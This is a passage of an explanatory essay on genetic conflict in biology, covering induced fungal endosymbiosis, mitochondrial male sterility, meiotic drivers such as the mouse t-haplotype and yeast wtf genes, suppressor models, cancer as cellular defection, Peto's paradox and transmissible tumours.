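Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, started such a partnership in the laboratory. They injected bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* through a hollow probe with an opening at most a thousandth of a millimetre wide. To check the method, they first injected *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* into a strain of the fungus where it naturally lives, and the fungus passed the bacteria on in its spores. They then tried *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, which multiplied quickly and formed dense clumps. The fungus built walls around the crowded sections and kept growing elsewhere. They found no *E. coli* in its spores, so the next generation did not inherit any.

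To create a new partnership, researchers injected the bacterium *M. rhizoxinica* into a fungal strain that normally has no resident bacteria. The bacteria spread without triggering the fungus's wall-building and got into a small share of the spores. But only 6.3% of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63% of those without.

Giger and colleagues labelled the bacteria with a fluorescent protein so a machine could pick out the spores that contained them. They grew new fungi from only these spores and repeated the process for ten rounds. By the end, 75% of the spores with bacteria germinated, about the same share as spores without bacteria. The share of spores that contained bacteria rose from 0.01% to as much as 24.1%.

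The fungus seems to have done most of the adapting. Giger and colleagues found nine mutations that had become common in the fungus and none in the bacterium, although their sequencing method could have missed large rearrangements. When they put the original bacterium into the evolved fungus, 88% of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair in the same test. Evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, and in the original pair, spores with fewer bacteria germinated better. These results may not apply to other hosts, since in insects the bacterial genome usually changes faster.

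The partnership still didn't last once the researchers stopped selecting spores with bacteria. The share of spores carrying bacteria fell below one in 100,000 after a single round in the original pairing, and after four or five rounds in the evolved one. To persist in nature, the bacterium would have to help the fungus more than it harmed it. It produces a precursor of rhizoxin, a toxin that protects natural hosts from amoebae and worms, and the new pair made rhizoxin as well. But nothing in the experiment attacked the fungus, so the toxin didn't help it.

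### Male-sterile plants

Mitochondria are far more integrated than any of these younger partners, but their genes can still spread at the expense of an organism's other genes. In many flowering plant species, some individuals produce no working pollen because of a gene in their mitochondria. Botanists call this cytoplasmic male sterility, after the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

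The conflict arises because plants usually pass on mitochondria through their seeds, not their pollen. Suppose an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 more on other plants. A male-sterile plant makes no pollen and uses the saved resources to produce 110 seeds. Its mitochondrial genes reach 110 seeds instead of 100, so selection on mitochondria favours sterility.

A nuclear gene has a 50% chance of reaching each of its plant's seeds, whether the plant is the mother or the father. On average, it reaches 100 of the ordinary plant's 200 seeds, but only 55 of the sterile plant's 110. Sterility would help nuclear genes only if it more than doubled the number of seeds a plant bears. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

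Most known restorer genes code for proteins that enter the mitochondria and destroy or block the RNA copied from the sterility gene. The nucleus can thus use imported proteins to suppress defection as well as to supply what the mitochondria need.

A population in which every plant has the right restorer gene looks free of conflict. If breeders cross it with plants that lack the restorer, some of the offspring inherit the sterility gene but not the restorer, and produce no pollen. Seed companies use these plants to produce hybrid seed because the plants can't fertilise themselves. New sterility genes can also arise after a plant has suppressed the old ones. Many sterility genes consist of pieces of other mitochondrial genes joined in a new order.

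### Inheritance from one parent

Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent causes this conflict but may prevent a worse one. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1981 that competition between organelles could explain why such inheritance is so common. If both parents contributed mitochondria, unrelated lineages would compete inside the same cell. A variant that copied itself faster could then spread even if it produced less energy.

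Baker's yeast cells inherit mitochondria from both parents. Some mutant yeast mitochondria have lost most of their DNA and can no longer support respiration. When a cell with these mitochondria mates with a normal one, the mutant mitochondria can still replace the normal ones in almost all the offspring.

When only the mother passes on mitochondria, all the mitochondria in an embryo are close relatives. A harmful variant can still arise by mutation and compete with the others in its own line, but it can't spread to healthy lines through mating. If it weakens its hosts enough, it dies out with them.

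Mammals destroy the father's mitochondria soon after fertilisation. Inheritance differs in other species, and some garden geraniums inherit chloroplasts from both parents. Biologists still debate whether conflict between organelles was the original reason for inheritance from one parent. When only mothers pass on mitochondria, selection cannot directly remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only males.

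### Was the bacterium a partner or a captive?

Much of the evidence suggests that the host gains control early. In *Angomonas*, some host proteins gather where the bacterium divides, and they resemble proteins that help organelles divide. Cereal weevils, a group of small beetles, produce an antimicrobial peptide (a short protein that can harm bacteria) that helps regulate the growth of their resident bacteria and keep them in place. *The role of antimicrobial peptides in the evolution of endosymbiotic protein import* proposes that protein import may have begun when hosts attacked bacteria with such peptides. In this account, the bacterium defended itself by taking in the peptides, and the host later used the same route to deliver other proteins.

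A bacterium can also control its host. In the natural partnership between *Rhizopus* and *Mycetohabitans*, the bacterium can grow alone in the laboratory, but the fungus normally can't produce spores without it. *Deazaflavin metabolite produced by endosymbiotic bacteria controls fungal host reproduction* traces this control to a substance the bacterium makes. But the fungus may be less dependent than it seemed. *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts*, an April 2026 study, found that light can bring back spore production without the bacteria. Karnkowska and colleagues add that many bacteria living in single-celled hosts have little or no apparent benefit for those hosts.

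A host can also become trapped with a deteriorating partner. As the bacterium loses genes, the host has to make up for more lost functions, and it may need a new partner to do so. In one mealybug, a sap-feeding insect, the older resident bacterium has a genome of only about 140,000 letters and now contains a second bacterium. The insect and both bacteria together make the amino acids the insect needs.

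Bacteria don't make choices, so calling the bacterium a "partner" or a "captive" can mislead. Biologists can ask whether its descendants did better inside the host than they would have done outside. By that measure the ancestor of mitochondria did extremely well, because its descendants live in almost every complex cell. Most of its genes did not do as well. Some survive in the nucleus, where they reproduce with the host's own genes and would survive even if the mitochondria disappeared. At least one organism has lost its mitochondria, the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*, which lives in animal guts.

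A host can lose or replace its bacterium even after the bacterium has come to depend on it. *Braarudosphaera* can lose its nitroplast in the laboratory when researchers supply it with nitrogen compounds, but the nitroplast depends on hundreds of its host's proteins. Weevils have had a bacterium called *Nardonella* for more than 100 million years. Its genome has shrunk to about 200 protein-coding genes, and its only remaining use seems to be making an ingredient for the insects' hard outer covering. About 20 million years ago, the ancestors of cereal weevils acquired a different bacterium, and *Nardonella* disappeared from their line.

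## What keeps genes from cheating the genome they share?

The genes in an animal's nucleus all depend on the same body, so a change that helps the body reproduce usually helps them all. But most animals have two copies of each nuclear gene, one from each parent, and pass on only one to each offspring, so the two copies also compete. A copy can therefore become more common by helping its carrier have more offspring, or by getting into more than half of the offspring its carrier has.

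Unlike nuclear and mitochondrial genes, these rivals take the same route to the next generation and compete for the same place in an egg or sperm. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe note in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (2024) that asexual species hardly have this problem. These species pass on all their genes together, so no gene can gain by leaving another behind.

### A fair lottery

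Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. A cell first copies its chromosomes, the long strands of DNA that carry its genes. The two versions of each chromosome, one from the mother and one from the father, then pair up and exchange matching stretches in a process called crossing over, or recombination. The cell then divides twice, and each of the four resulting cells receives one version of every chromosome. Two of the four carry the mother's copy of any given gene and two carry the father's, so each copy has a 50% chance of reaching a particular offspring.

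This rule, Mendel's first law, holds for most genes in most sexual species that biologists have checked, according to *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022).

Different chromosomes sort independently. A sperm that receives the version of one chromosome that came from the man's mother has an even chance of receiving her version of another, so biologists call genes on different chromosomes unlinked. Genes close together on the same chromosome are linked, and are usually inherited together because crossing over rarely separates them.

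In meiotic drive, a gene or a group of linked genes breaks Mendel's law by getting into more than half of its carrier's successful eggs, sperm or spores. Biologists often call this cheating, although the genes have no intentions. A mutation happens to bias inheritance in its own favor and becomes more common as a result. In females, only one of the four cells produced by meiosis becomes an egg, so a chromosome can drive by ending up in that cell more than half the time. Many of the best-known drivers act in males instead and disable the sperm that lack them.

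### Mice, flies and yeast

The t-haplotype is a variant of a large region of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one t-haplotype and one ordinary copy of the region makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, yet up to 99% of his offspring inherit the t-haplotype, as the review *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* reports. Several genes in the region, called distorters, make sperm swim poorly. Bridges between developing sperm cells let the distorters' products reach all of them, as *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa* describes. The t-haplotype also has a responder gene, whose protein protects against this damage. The protein stays in the cell that made it, so it protects only sperm with the t-haplotype.

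These sperm work no better than those of a normal male and win only because the distorters have damaged their rivals. The t-haplotype is more than a million years old, according to *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus*, and about 10% of wild house mice carry it, according to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*.

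*Segregation Distorter* (SD), a group of genes on chromosome 2 of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, kills rival sperm. Its main component is a shortened duplicate of a gene that helps move molecules into and out of the nucleus. SD targets *Responder*, a stretch of repeated DNA also on chromosome 2. Ordinary chromosomes often have hundreds of repeats or more, which makes them sensitive to SD, but SD chromosomes have too few to be sensitive, so the sperm that carry them survive.

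Geneticists still don't know exactly how SD kills. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, compared two kinds of SD chromosome. With one kind, the flies' testes contained unusually few small RNAs from *Responder*, and drive weakened when the researchers made the flies produce more *Responder* RNA. They found neither effect with the other kind, although both kinds have the same main driver.

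*wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* (Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues, 2017) showed that a single gene in fission yeast, *wtf4*, kills the spores that don't inherit it. Spores are the yeast's equivalent of eggs and sperm. The cell makes both a poison and an antidote from the gene by reading it from two different starting points. The poison reaches all the spores, but only those with the gene have enough antidote to survive. If both parents contributed the gene, every spore has the antidote and none dies of the poison. According to *Veni, vidi, vici*, four *wtf* genes still killed spores that didn't inherit them after researchers moved the genes elsewhere in the genome, so they don't need particular neighbours.

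### When does a driver spread?

Suppose that individuals with one copy of a driver pass it to a share k of their offspring and have a fraction c fewer offspring than others do. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual has two offspring on average, so each of its gene copies leaves 2 × ½ = 1 copy. While the driver is rare, almost all its carriers have only one copy of it. Each carrier has 2(1 − c) offspring and passes the driver to a share k of them, so the driver becomes more common if

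2k(1 − c) > 1

With k = 0.95, the driver can spread as long as c is below 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%. Such a gene can therefore spread even if it nearly halves the number of offspring its carriers have. If the driver acts only in males, as the t-haplotype and SD do, the average k over both sexes is 0.725, and the limit falls to about 31%.

Killing rivals can cancel a driver's whole advantage. If a yeast driver destroys every spore without it, then k = 1 and c = 0.5, so 2k(1 − c) equals 1 and a rare driver gains nothing. It gains once it is common enough for the deaths to reduce competition noticeably, or if the surviving spores can use resources the dead ones would have consumed. Male animals usually make far more sperm than they need, so losing half may reduce their number of offspring by less than half.

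A driver that spreads doesn't always replace the ordinary copy. Suppose it does no harm to individuals with one copy but kills all those with two, and it drives in both sexes. Let p be its frequency among eggs and sperm. Of the zygotes, or fertilised eggs, a share p² have two drivers and die, and a share 2p(1 − p) have one. In the next generation, the driver's frequency among eggs and sperm is

2p(1 − p)k / (1 − p²) = 2kp / (1 + p)

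The driver's frequency, p, stops changing when p = 2k − 1, where k is the fraction of a single-copy carrier's gametes that contain the driver. With k = 0.95, the driver settles at a frequency of 0.9, and 0.9² = 81% of zygotes inherit two copies and die in every generation. Below that frequency, the driver gains more from its biased transmission than it loses through the deaths, so natural selection makes it more common.

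If the same driver works only in males, about 28% of zygotes die and 77% of the survivors carry it. Veller lists the t-haplotype and SD among the drivers that mainly harm individuals with two copies, but both are much rarer than one would expect from this calculation. SD makes up less than 10% of the second chromosomes in each wild population, as Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) note in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*.

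### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that the rest of the genome keeps such genes in check. Most genes are unlinked to any given driver, so they are in the favoured sperm only half the time. They don't share the driver's gain, but they do lose when it reduces their carrier's number of offspring. If one of these genes mutates in a way that suppresses the driver, selection can favour the mutation. The genes that would benefit from suppression far outnumber the driver and its close neighbours, so Leigh called them a "parliament of genes".

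Veller attributes the suppressor's spread to which genes are inherited together. In a male with one driver, a suppressor gets into half of the successful sperm whether or not it works. If it works, fewer of the sperm that contain it also contain the driver, so its copies end up in healthier offspring. The population's benefit from fair transmission doesn't explain the spread, because individuals without the suppressor would benefit too. In 1985, the biologist Ilan Eshel showed that selection on unlinked genes always favours changes that bring transmission closer to one half.

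This advantage can be tiny. In Veller's model, if a driver gets into 52.5% of eggs and sperm and lowers the fitness of individuals with two copies by 10%, an unlinked suppressor has an advantage of about 0.1% per generation. A suppressor that arises right beside the ordinary copy of the gene has an advantage of about 2.5%, because it is always inherited with the healthier version. If it arises beside the driver instead, it is almost certain to disappear. Even allowing for both possibilities, a suppressor this closely linked is about ten times as likely to become established as an unlinked one.

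Unlinked suppressors can make up for this disadvantage by being more numerous. If chromosomes were equally long and never crossed over, most suppressors of this weak driver would come from other chromosomes only in species with more than 11 pairs. For a driver that gets into 75% of eggs and sperm, more than two pairs would be enough. Veller concludes that the "parliament" usually suppresses strong drivers, while a "party" of linked genes may suppress weak ones, especially if suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness.

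Suppressors can be very common in nature. Chang and colleagues crossed SD flies with 90 strains from North Carolina and found suppressors in more than half of them. Only two strains seemed to have lost most of the repeats that SD attacks. SD males with one strong suppressor had about 225 offspring each, compared with 104 for SD males without it. Nearly all of the 104 and about half of the 225 would have inherited SD. In this laboratory test, drive therefore gave SD few, if any, more copies than fair transmission would have.

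The suppressors may not have become common because of SD, however. They are also common in some populations without it, including one in Texas.

### A model of suppression

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled Leigh's argument as it applies to distorters, genes that gain by changing a trait of the whole organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. A distorter spreads under the same condition as the driver above. An unlinked suppressor can then spread if it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces offspring by 1%, a distorter that reduces them by 0.5% can persist, but one that reduces them by 5% will eventually disappear.

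Weak distorters therefore survive but do little harm, while among strong ones, the stronger usually disappear faster. Selection tends to strengthen weak distorters, since a stronger version gets into more offspring. This continues until the extra harm outweighs the extra transmission, and by then the distorter will often be harmful enough for a suppressor to spread.

The result depends on suppressors arising soon enough and doing little harm to the organism that carries them. Scott and West expect the harm to be small when a suppressor works by RNA interference, in which small RNA molecules destroy the distorter's RNA before the cell can make a protein from it. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a suppressor called *Nmy* silences a distorter on the X chromosome this way. According to *Distorted Sex Ratios*, *Nmy* arose from a copy of the distorter that moved to chromosome 3.

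Scott and West also modelled the delay before a suppressor arises. Let θ be the share of genes that would gain from a distortion. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and each then spreads quickly, the average distortion over time is about θ/(1 − θ) of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. In human females, genes on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus would gain from a surplus of daughters. They make up about 4% of all genes, so the average distortion would be 0.04/0.96, or about 4% of the unsuppressed level. A larger genome produces proportionally more distorters and suppressors, so its size doesn't affect this average. The formula becomes less accurate when θ is large, because several distorters can then be active at once.

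Evidence from flies fits the model. When researchers cross *Drosophila* species, some hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor, and the sex ratio of offspring shifts. In experiments on two species, populations with a driver on the X chromosome evolved suppression.

But Scott and West left out transposons and drivers such as SD, which can spread without changing the organism's traits. Their results therefore help explain why organisms' traits mostly serve the whole organism, but they don't show that meiosis itself will stay fair.

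### Recombination

Crossing over can also help keep inheritance fair. The t-haplotype and SD each need both genes that damage sperm and a version of another gene or DNA sequence that protects against the damage. If crossing over separates them, it can create what *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* calls a "suicide" haplotype, a chromosome that damages the sperm carrying it. *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (Haig and Grafen, 1991) proposed that this is one reason recombination evolved. If new drive systems keep arising, selection favours genes that increase crossing over, because they break up these systems and reduce the harm to the organism.

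Many drivers have lasted because something stops them from crossing over. The t-haplotype has four large inversions, stretches of chromosome that have turned end to end. An inverted stretch rarely exchanges DNA with an ordinary one, so its genes stay together. Most SD chromosomes have inversions too. With so little exchange, harmful mutations tend to build up, as they do in organelles.

More crossing over does not always help limit cheating. A *wtf* gene makes both the poison and the antidote, so crossing over between genes can't separate them. Crossing over also affects whether two copies of a gene separate in the first or the second division of meiosis. Haig (2010), in *Games in tetrads*, showed that some drivers could exploit this timing, especially in females. Brandvain and Coop (2011), in *Scrambling eggs*, argue that drive in females can change how much crossing over females have. This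 may help explain why the amount often differs between the sexes.

### Where suppression fails

Genes linked to a driver can gain from helping it. SD chromosomes have at least three known enhancers, which strengthen the drive and spread with the driver.

The X and Y chromosomes are especially vulnerable to drive because they don't recombine with each other along most of their length. *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* explains that any gene on the X can therefore drive against any target on the Y with no risk of a suicide haplotype. A male with such a driver has mostly daughters. When females outnumber males, males have more offspring on average, so genes on other chromosomes gain by restoring the balance. Scott and West report that most species with a driver on the X also have suppressors on the Y and other chromosomes.

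Transposons, pieces of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome, gain an advantage even when transmission is fair. Each copy may have a one-half chance of being passed to an offspring, but a transposon with copies on many chromosomes will reach almost every offspring. Cells silence many transposons, but the silencing can spread to nearby genes and disrupt them. Ågren and colleagues also point out that silencing one transposon leaves many others.

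A driver can also spread through the whole population before a suppressor arises. Every individual then has two copies, so the driver has no rivals left to exclude. If its only harm came from killing rivals, as with a *wtf* gene, that harm stops too, and a suppressor would bring no benefit. The driver can become active again if its carriers mate with members of a population that lacks it. The *wtf* family has existed for over 100 million years, according to *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*.

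A gene that suppresses a cheating gene may also gain an unfair advantage in inheritance. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018), in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, found a *wtf* gene in laboratory yeast that makes only an antidote. This gene weakens the driver *wtf13*, but it rescues only the spores that inherit it, so it also ends up in more than half of the survivors.

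### Is it a parliament?

Fair transmission depends mainly on how meiosis mixes genes. Because chromosomes sort independently and cross over, most genes do not benefit from any particular driver, a gene that biases transmission in its own favor. Transmission then stays fair only if genes that suppress drivers arise in time and do less harm than they prevent.

Genes have conflicting interests, as the word "parliament" suggests, but they don't settle them by majority vote. A driver isn't weakened just because thousands of other genes would do better without it, and a single suppressor can be enough to stop it. The size of the majority still matters because every gene in it is another place where a suppressor might arise by mutation. Some suppressors don't belong to that majority, because they are linked to the driver or, like the antidote gene in yeast, gain an unfair advantage of their own.

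Ågren, Haig and McCoy (2022), in *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering*, compare meiosis with randomly redrawing electoral districts. Politicians gerrymander by drawing boundaries to favour their own side, which is harder if the boundaries keep changing at random. Meiosis similarly changes which genes are inherited together every generation. This comparison fits drivers better than the comparison with a parliament, because it also explains why the t-haplotype and SD have inversions, inside which the boundaries hardly change.

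## Why do cells break away from the body, and what limits them?

An animal's body usually begins as one fertilised egg, so its cells start out as clones with nothing to compete over. But cells make errors when they copy their DNA, and these mutations gradually make them less alike. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster or live longer than its neighbours, that cell's descendants become more common. This is natural selection within a single body, and it can lead to cancer.

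### Selection among cells

A cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous. If one mutation lets the cell multiply, the next becomes more likely because there are more cells that could acquire it. Suppose the next mutation occurs once in a million cell divisions. A single cell is very unlikely to acquire it the next time it divides, but if that cell has already multiplied into a million, about one of them will acquire it the next time they all divide.

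Later mutations may let the cells invade neighbouring tissue or travel through the blood to other organs (metastasis). The growing tumours take nutrients and destroy working tissue until the animal dies, and the cancer cells die with it. Selection among cells favours those that multiply fastest at the moment, even if they destroy the body they all depend on.

*Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology* describes a model in which a few early mutations in a tumour drive the cancer, while many later ones don't affect growth and become common or rare by chance.

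### Five kinds of cooperation

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five ways the cells of a body cooperate and how cancer disrupts each of them.

| Form of cooperation | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Most cells divide only when the body needs new ones | Cells keep dividing |
| Controlled cell death | Damaged or unneeded cells kill themselves | Such cells survive |
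| Division of labour | Cells specialise, for example as muscle or skin | Cells lose their specialisation |
| Sharing of resources | Blood carries oxygen and food to all tissues | Tumours attract new blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Care of the surroundings | Cells clear waste and maintain the material between them | Cells break down this material and invade |

Aktipis and colleagues say that a cell cheats if it breaks the body's shared rules and multiplies more as a result. They looked for cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, whose complex bodies evolved independently at least seven times. They found loss of specialisation in every form of multicellular life, although it is not on the usual list of cancer's hallmarks.

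Bodies have several defences against cells that multiply when they shouldn't. Checks inside the cell can permanently stop it from dividing or make it kill itself. Its death does little to stop its genes from being passed on, because the body's other cells carry the same ones.

The checks overlap, so a cell has to lose more than one to break away. If two independent checks each fail in one cell in a million, both fail in only one in a trillion. The protection is weaker in practice, because a cell that has lost one check may multiply, and any of its descendants could then lose the other.

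The immune system also defends the body by killing cells that display abnormal proteins. It often misses cancer cells, which are the body's own cells and still resemble healthy ones. According to Aktipis and colleagues, tumours can benefit from an immune response, because inflammation helps them grow.

These defences use energy, and natural selection has little effect on diseases that strike after an animal has finished reproducing. Selection may therefore favour defences that delay most cancers until old age rather than prevent them forever.

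### Why offspring rarely inherit a tumour

A tumour can kill an animal without affecting the offspring the animal has already had, partly because each generation starts from a single cell. Suppose a mutation that speeds up division is present in 10% of an animal's cells. If offspring grew from a random clump of 50 cells, about 99.5% of them would start with at least one mutant cell, and selection among cells could continue in the offspring. If they grew from one random cell, 90% would have no mutants. In the other 10%, every cell would be a mutant, with no normal cells to exploit. A body made entirely of such cells would probably develop badly or die, which would remove the mutation from the population.

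Most animals also have a separate germline, the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm, so a mutation in a liver cell can't reach the next generation, however many descendants the cell has. Any tumour has to evolve afresh, even in people who inherit a mutation that makes cancer more likely. Such a mutation comes from an egg or sperm and is in all their cells from the start.

Plants manage without an early separation of this kind. Their flowers grow from the same shoot tips as their leaves, so a mutation in a shoot can end up in seeds. But each seed's embryo still grows from a single cell, and rigid cell walls keep a plant's cells from moving around its body.

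Tumours can pass from parent to offspring when the offspring doesn't start as a single cell. This can happen in hydras, freshwater polyps that can reproduce by budding, in which a group of cells on the parent's side grows into a new animal and detaches. Tissot, Meliani and colleagues (2024), in *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra*, collected hydras from a French lake and fed them heavily, which encourages tumours. Of the buds from parents with tumours, 24% developed tumours, compared with 7% from tumour-free parents. The researchers kept breeding from the affected animals, and by the fourth generation 84% of buds developed tumours.

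Buds are genetic copies of their parents, so some may have inherited a susceptibility to tumours rather than the tumour cells themselves. The researchers also chose which animals to breed from, whereas in a lake the tumours might have died out because they weakened their hosts. Still, the experiment suggests that a tumour can quickly become hereditary when offspring develop from many of the parent's cells.

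The body has a lasting advantage over cells that break away because it starts from a single cell and has a separate germline. Genes that improve its defences pass from parent to offspring and can accumulate over millions of years. An ordinary tumour may evolve ways around those defences, but those adaptations disappear when the animal dies, and the next tumour starts again from a normal cell.

### Do larger animals get more cancer?

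If every cell can become cancerous, an animal with more cells should be at greater risk. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a simple formula. If each of C cells has a chance p of becoming malignant in a given period, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>C</sup>

If p is one in a million, the risk is 1% for an animal with 10,000 cells, 63% for one with a million, and 95% for one with three million.

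Lifespan should matter even more, because a cell needs time to collect several mutations. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives an approximation by the epidemiologist Richard Peto:

K ≈ Dt⁶

Here K is the underlying risk, D is body size and t is lifespan. Doubling an animal's size doubles the risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 2⁶, or 64. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, which would make their underlying risk 1,000 × 30⁶, or roughly 730 billion times as high. Yet cancer isn't much more common in humans than in mice. Peto pointed out this mismatch in the 1970s, and biologists call it Peto's paradox.

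The usual explanation is that large, long-lived species have evolved better defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps stop or kill damaged cells. In rodents heavier than about 10 kg, most body tissues suppress telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing. Large species also seem to limit mutation. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites a finding that the number of mutations in body cells varies only about threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

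Within a species, larger individuals get more cancer, as studies of humans and dogs have found. A tall person has more cells than a short one but roughly the same inherited defences.

*Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) tested the paradox with records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem results for 11,840 animals. The share of recorded deaths due to cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body size explained less than 1% of this variation. Doubling a species' body mass was associated with a cancer risk about 3% lower, and doubling its adult life expectancy with a risk about 25% higher, but neither effect was statistically significant.

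Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Larger species had more malignant tumours in all four groups. Birds and mammals whose size had evolved quickly had fewer tumours than expected, which Butler and colleagues took as a sign of better defences. They estimated that an Asian elephant has about as much cancer as expected in an animal a tenth of its size.

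Much of the disagreement is about how to define Peto's paradox. Butler and colleagues treat it as the claim that size and cancer are unrelated, so any clear increase in cancer with size refutes it. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's puzzle was why cancer increases so much less than the number of cells. Simons makes the same point with Butler and colleagues' results, in which the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to 7% while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. The two sides partly agree, because Butler and colleagues also conclude that large birds and mammals have less cancer than their size would predict.

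Vincze and colleagues counted only cancers that contributed to an animal's death, while Butler and colleagues counted all malignant tumours, whether or not they killed the animal. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed both kinds of data with one method. In mammals, larger species had slightly more malignant tumours but slightly fewer cancer deaths. Large animals may be better at surviving tumours, or a tumour may have to grow larger to kill them. Zoos may also take better care of large animals.

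Dujon and colleagues don't think the existing data can settle the question. With fewer than 25 post-mortems for a species, a true cancer rate of 10% is hard to distinguish from zero, and many species have only a few more than that. When the researchers reshuffled the number of post-mortems among species, some trends lost statistical significance. Zoo animals may also get more cancer than wild ones, or different kinds, because they live and eat differently.

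The statistical dispute continues. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*, again found that tumours are more common in larger species, and that malignant ones are rarer in lineages whose size evolved quickly. Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, analysed the same data as proportions of animals instead of numbers of tumours and found no link with the speed of size evolution. They call Butler's method deeply flawed because, they say, it adds or subtracts a fixed number of tumours however many animals were examined. That objection is hard to reconcile with the Poisson regression Butler and colleagues describe, which normally multiplies the expected number of tumours. But the result on the speed of size evolution is sensitive to the choice of method, so it is weaker evidence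 for evolved defences than the small overall effect of size.

Whichever analysis is right, one body can have thousands of times as many cells as another without a comparable increase in cancer. More cells create more opportunities for defection, but defences can evolve as bodies get larger.

### Tumours that outlive their hosts

A cancer usually dies with its host, but a few have survived by spreading to new animals. The cancer cells themselves move between hosts and keep dividing, so the tumour in each new host descends from the cells of an animal that may have died long ago. Tissot and colleagues count 14 such cancers in the wild: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and 11 in bivalves, which include clams and mussels. There may be others that biologists haven't recognised.

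Transmission is difficult because the cells have to leave one body, survive the journey, settle in another and avoid its immune system. The tumour still dies out unless its cells then infect enough animals to start an epidemic before their hosts die.

The oldest known case is canine transmissible venereal tumour, a cancer that dogs pass on mainly by mating. A researcher transplanted it from one dog to another in 1876, but a virus could still have been turning each new dog's own cells cancerous. Genetic evidence later ruled this out. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, tumours from different dogs share the same piece of inserted DNA beside a gene that promotes growth, and their other genetic markers also point to a single ancestor.

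That ancestor, a dog, lived about 4,000–8,500 years ago, according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. An earlier estimate, in *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, was about 11,000 years ago. The tumour now infects dogs in at least 90 countries.

This dog tumour has lasted partly because it rarely kills, and it has had little effect on dog populations. Early in its growth, it displays few of the surface proteins that immune systems use to recognise foreign tissue. Later it displays more, and the dog's immune system often destroys it, usually within three to nine months. By then the dog may have infected others. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* notes that the tumour can kill puppies and dogs with weak immune systems, which suggests that immunity normally stops it.

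Researchers sequenced the mitochondrial DNA of 449 tumours and found that the dog cancer had replaced its mitochondria with those of its hosts at least five times. The new mitochondria may have saved it from Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in asexual lineages.

Tasmanian devils spread two contagious cancers by biting each other on the face. The cells of the first, which biologists recorded in 1996, display very few of the proteins that would mark them as foreign. The cells of the second, identified in 2014, do display such proteins, but these may resemble the host's own closely enough for the cells to escape immune attack. Infected devils usually die, and the devil population has fallen steeply since the first tumour appeared. Tissot and colleagues suggest that the first tumour is now evolving together with its host, as a long-established parasite would.

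In clams and mussels, transmissible cancer resembles leukaemia, and its cells can reach new hosts through seawater. Bivalves lack the kind of immunity that makes vertebrates reject transplanted tissue, which may help explain why most known transmissible cancers are in this group. Some of these cancers have spread to other species. Aktipis and colleagues report that, in some populations of soft-shell clams, up to 95% have the leukaemia in autumn, compared with around 10% during the rest of the year.

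A transmissible cancer doesn't seem to need a particularly stable or unstable genome. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* found that the first devil tumour had no more mutations than some human cancers, although its cells had probably divided many more times. But the soft-shell clam cancer is more than 200 years old and its chromosomes are still breaking and rearranging, according to *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria*.

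### Is it secession?

"Defection" describes cancer better than "secession", because it doesn't require any attempt to leave. When a province secedes, its leaders usually want to leave and expect to govern it afterwards. Cells have no such aims, and most cancers stay in the body, live on its blood supply and die when it does.

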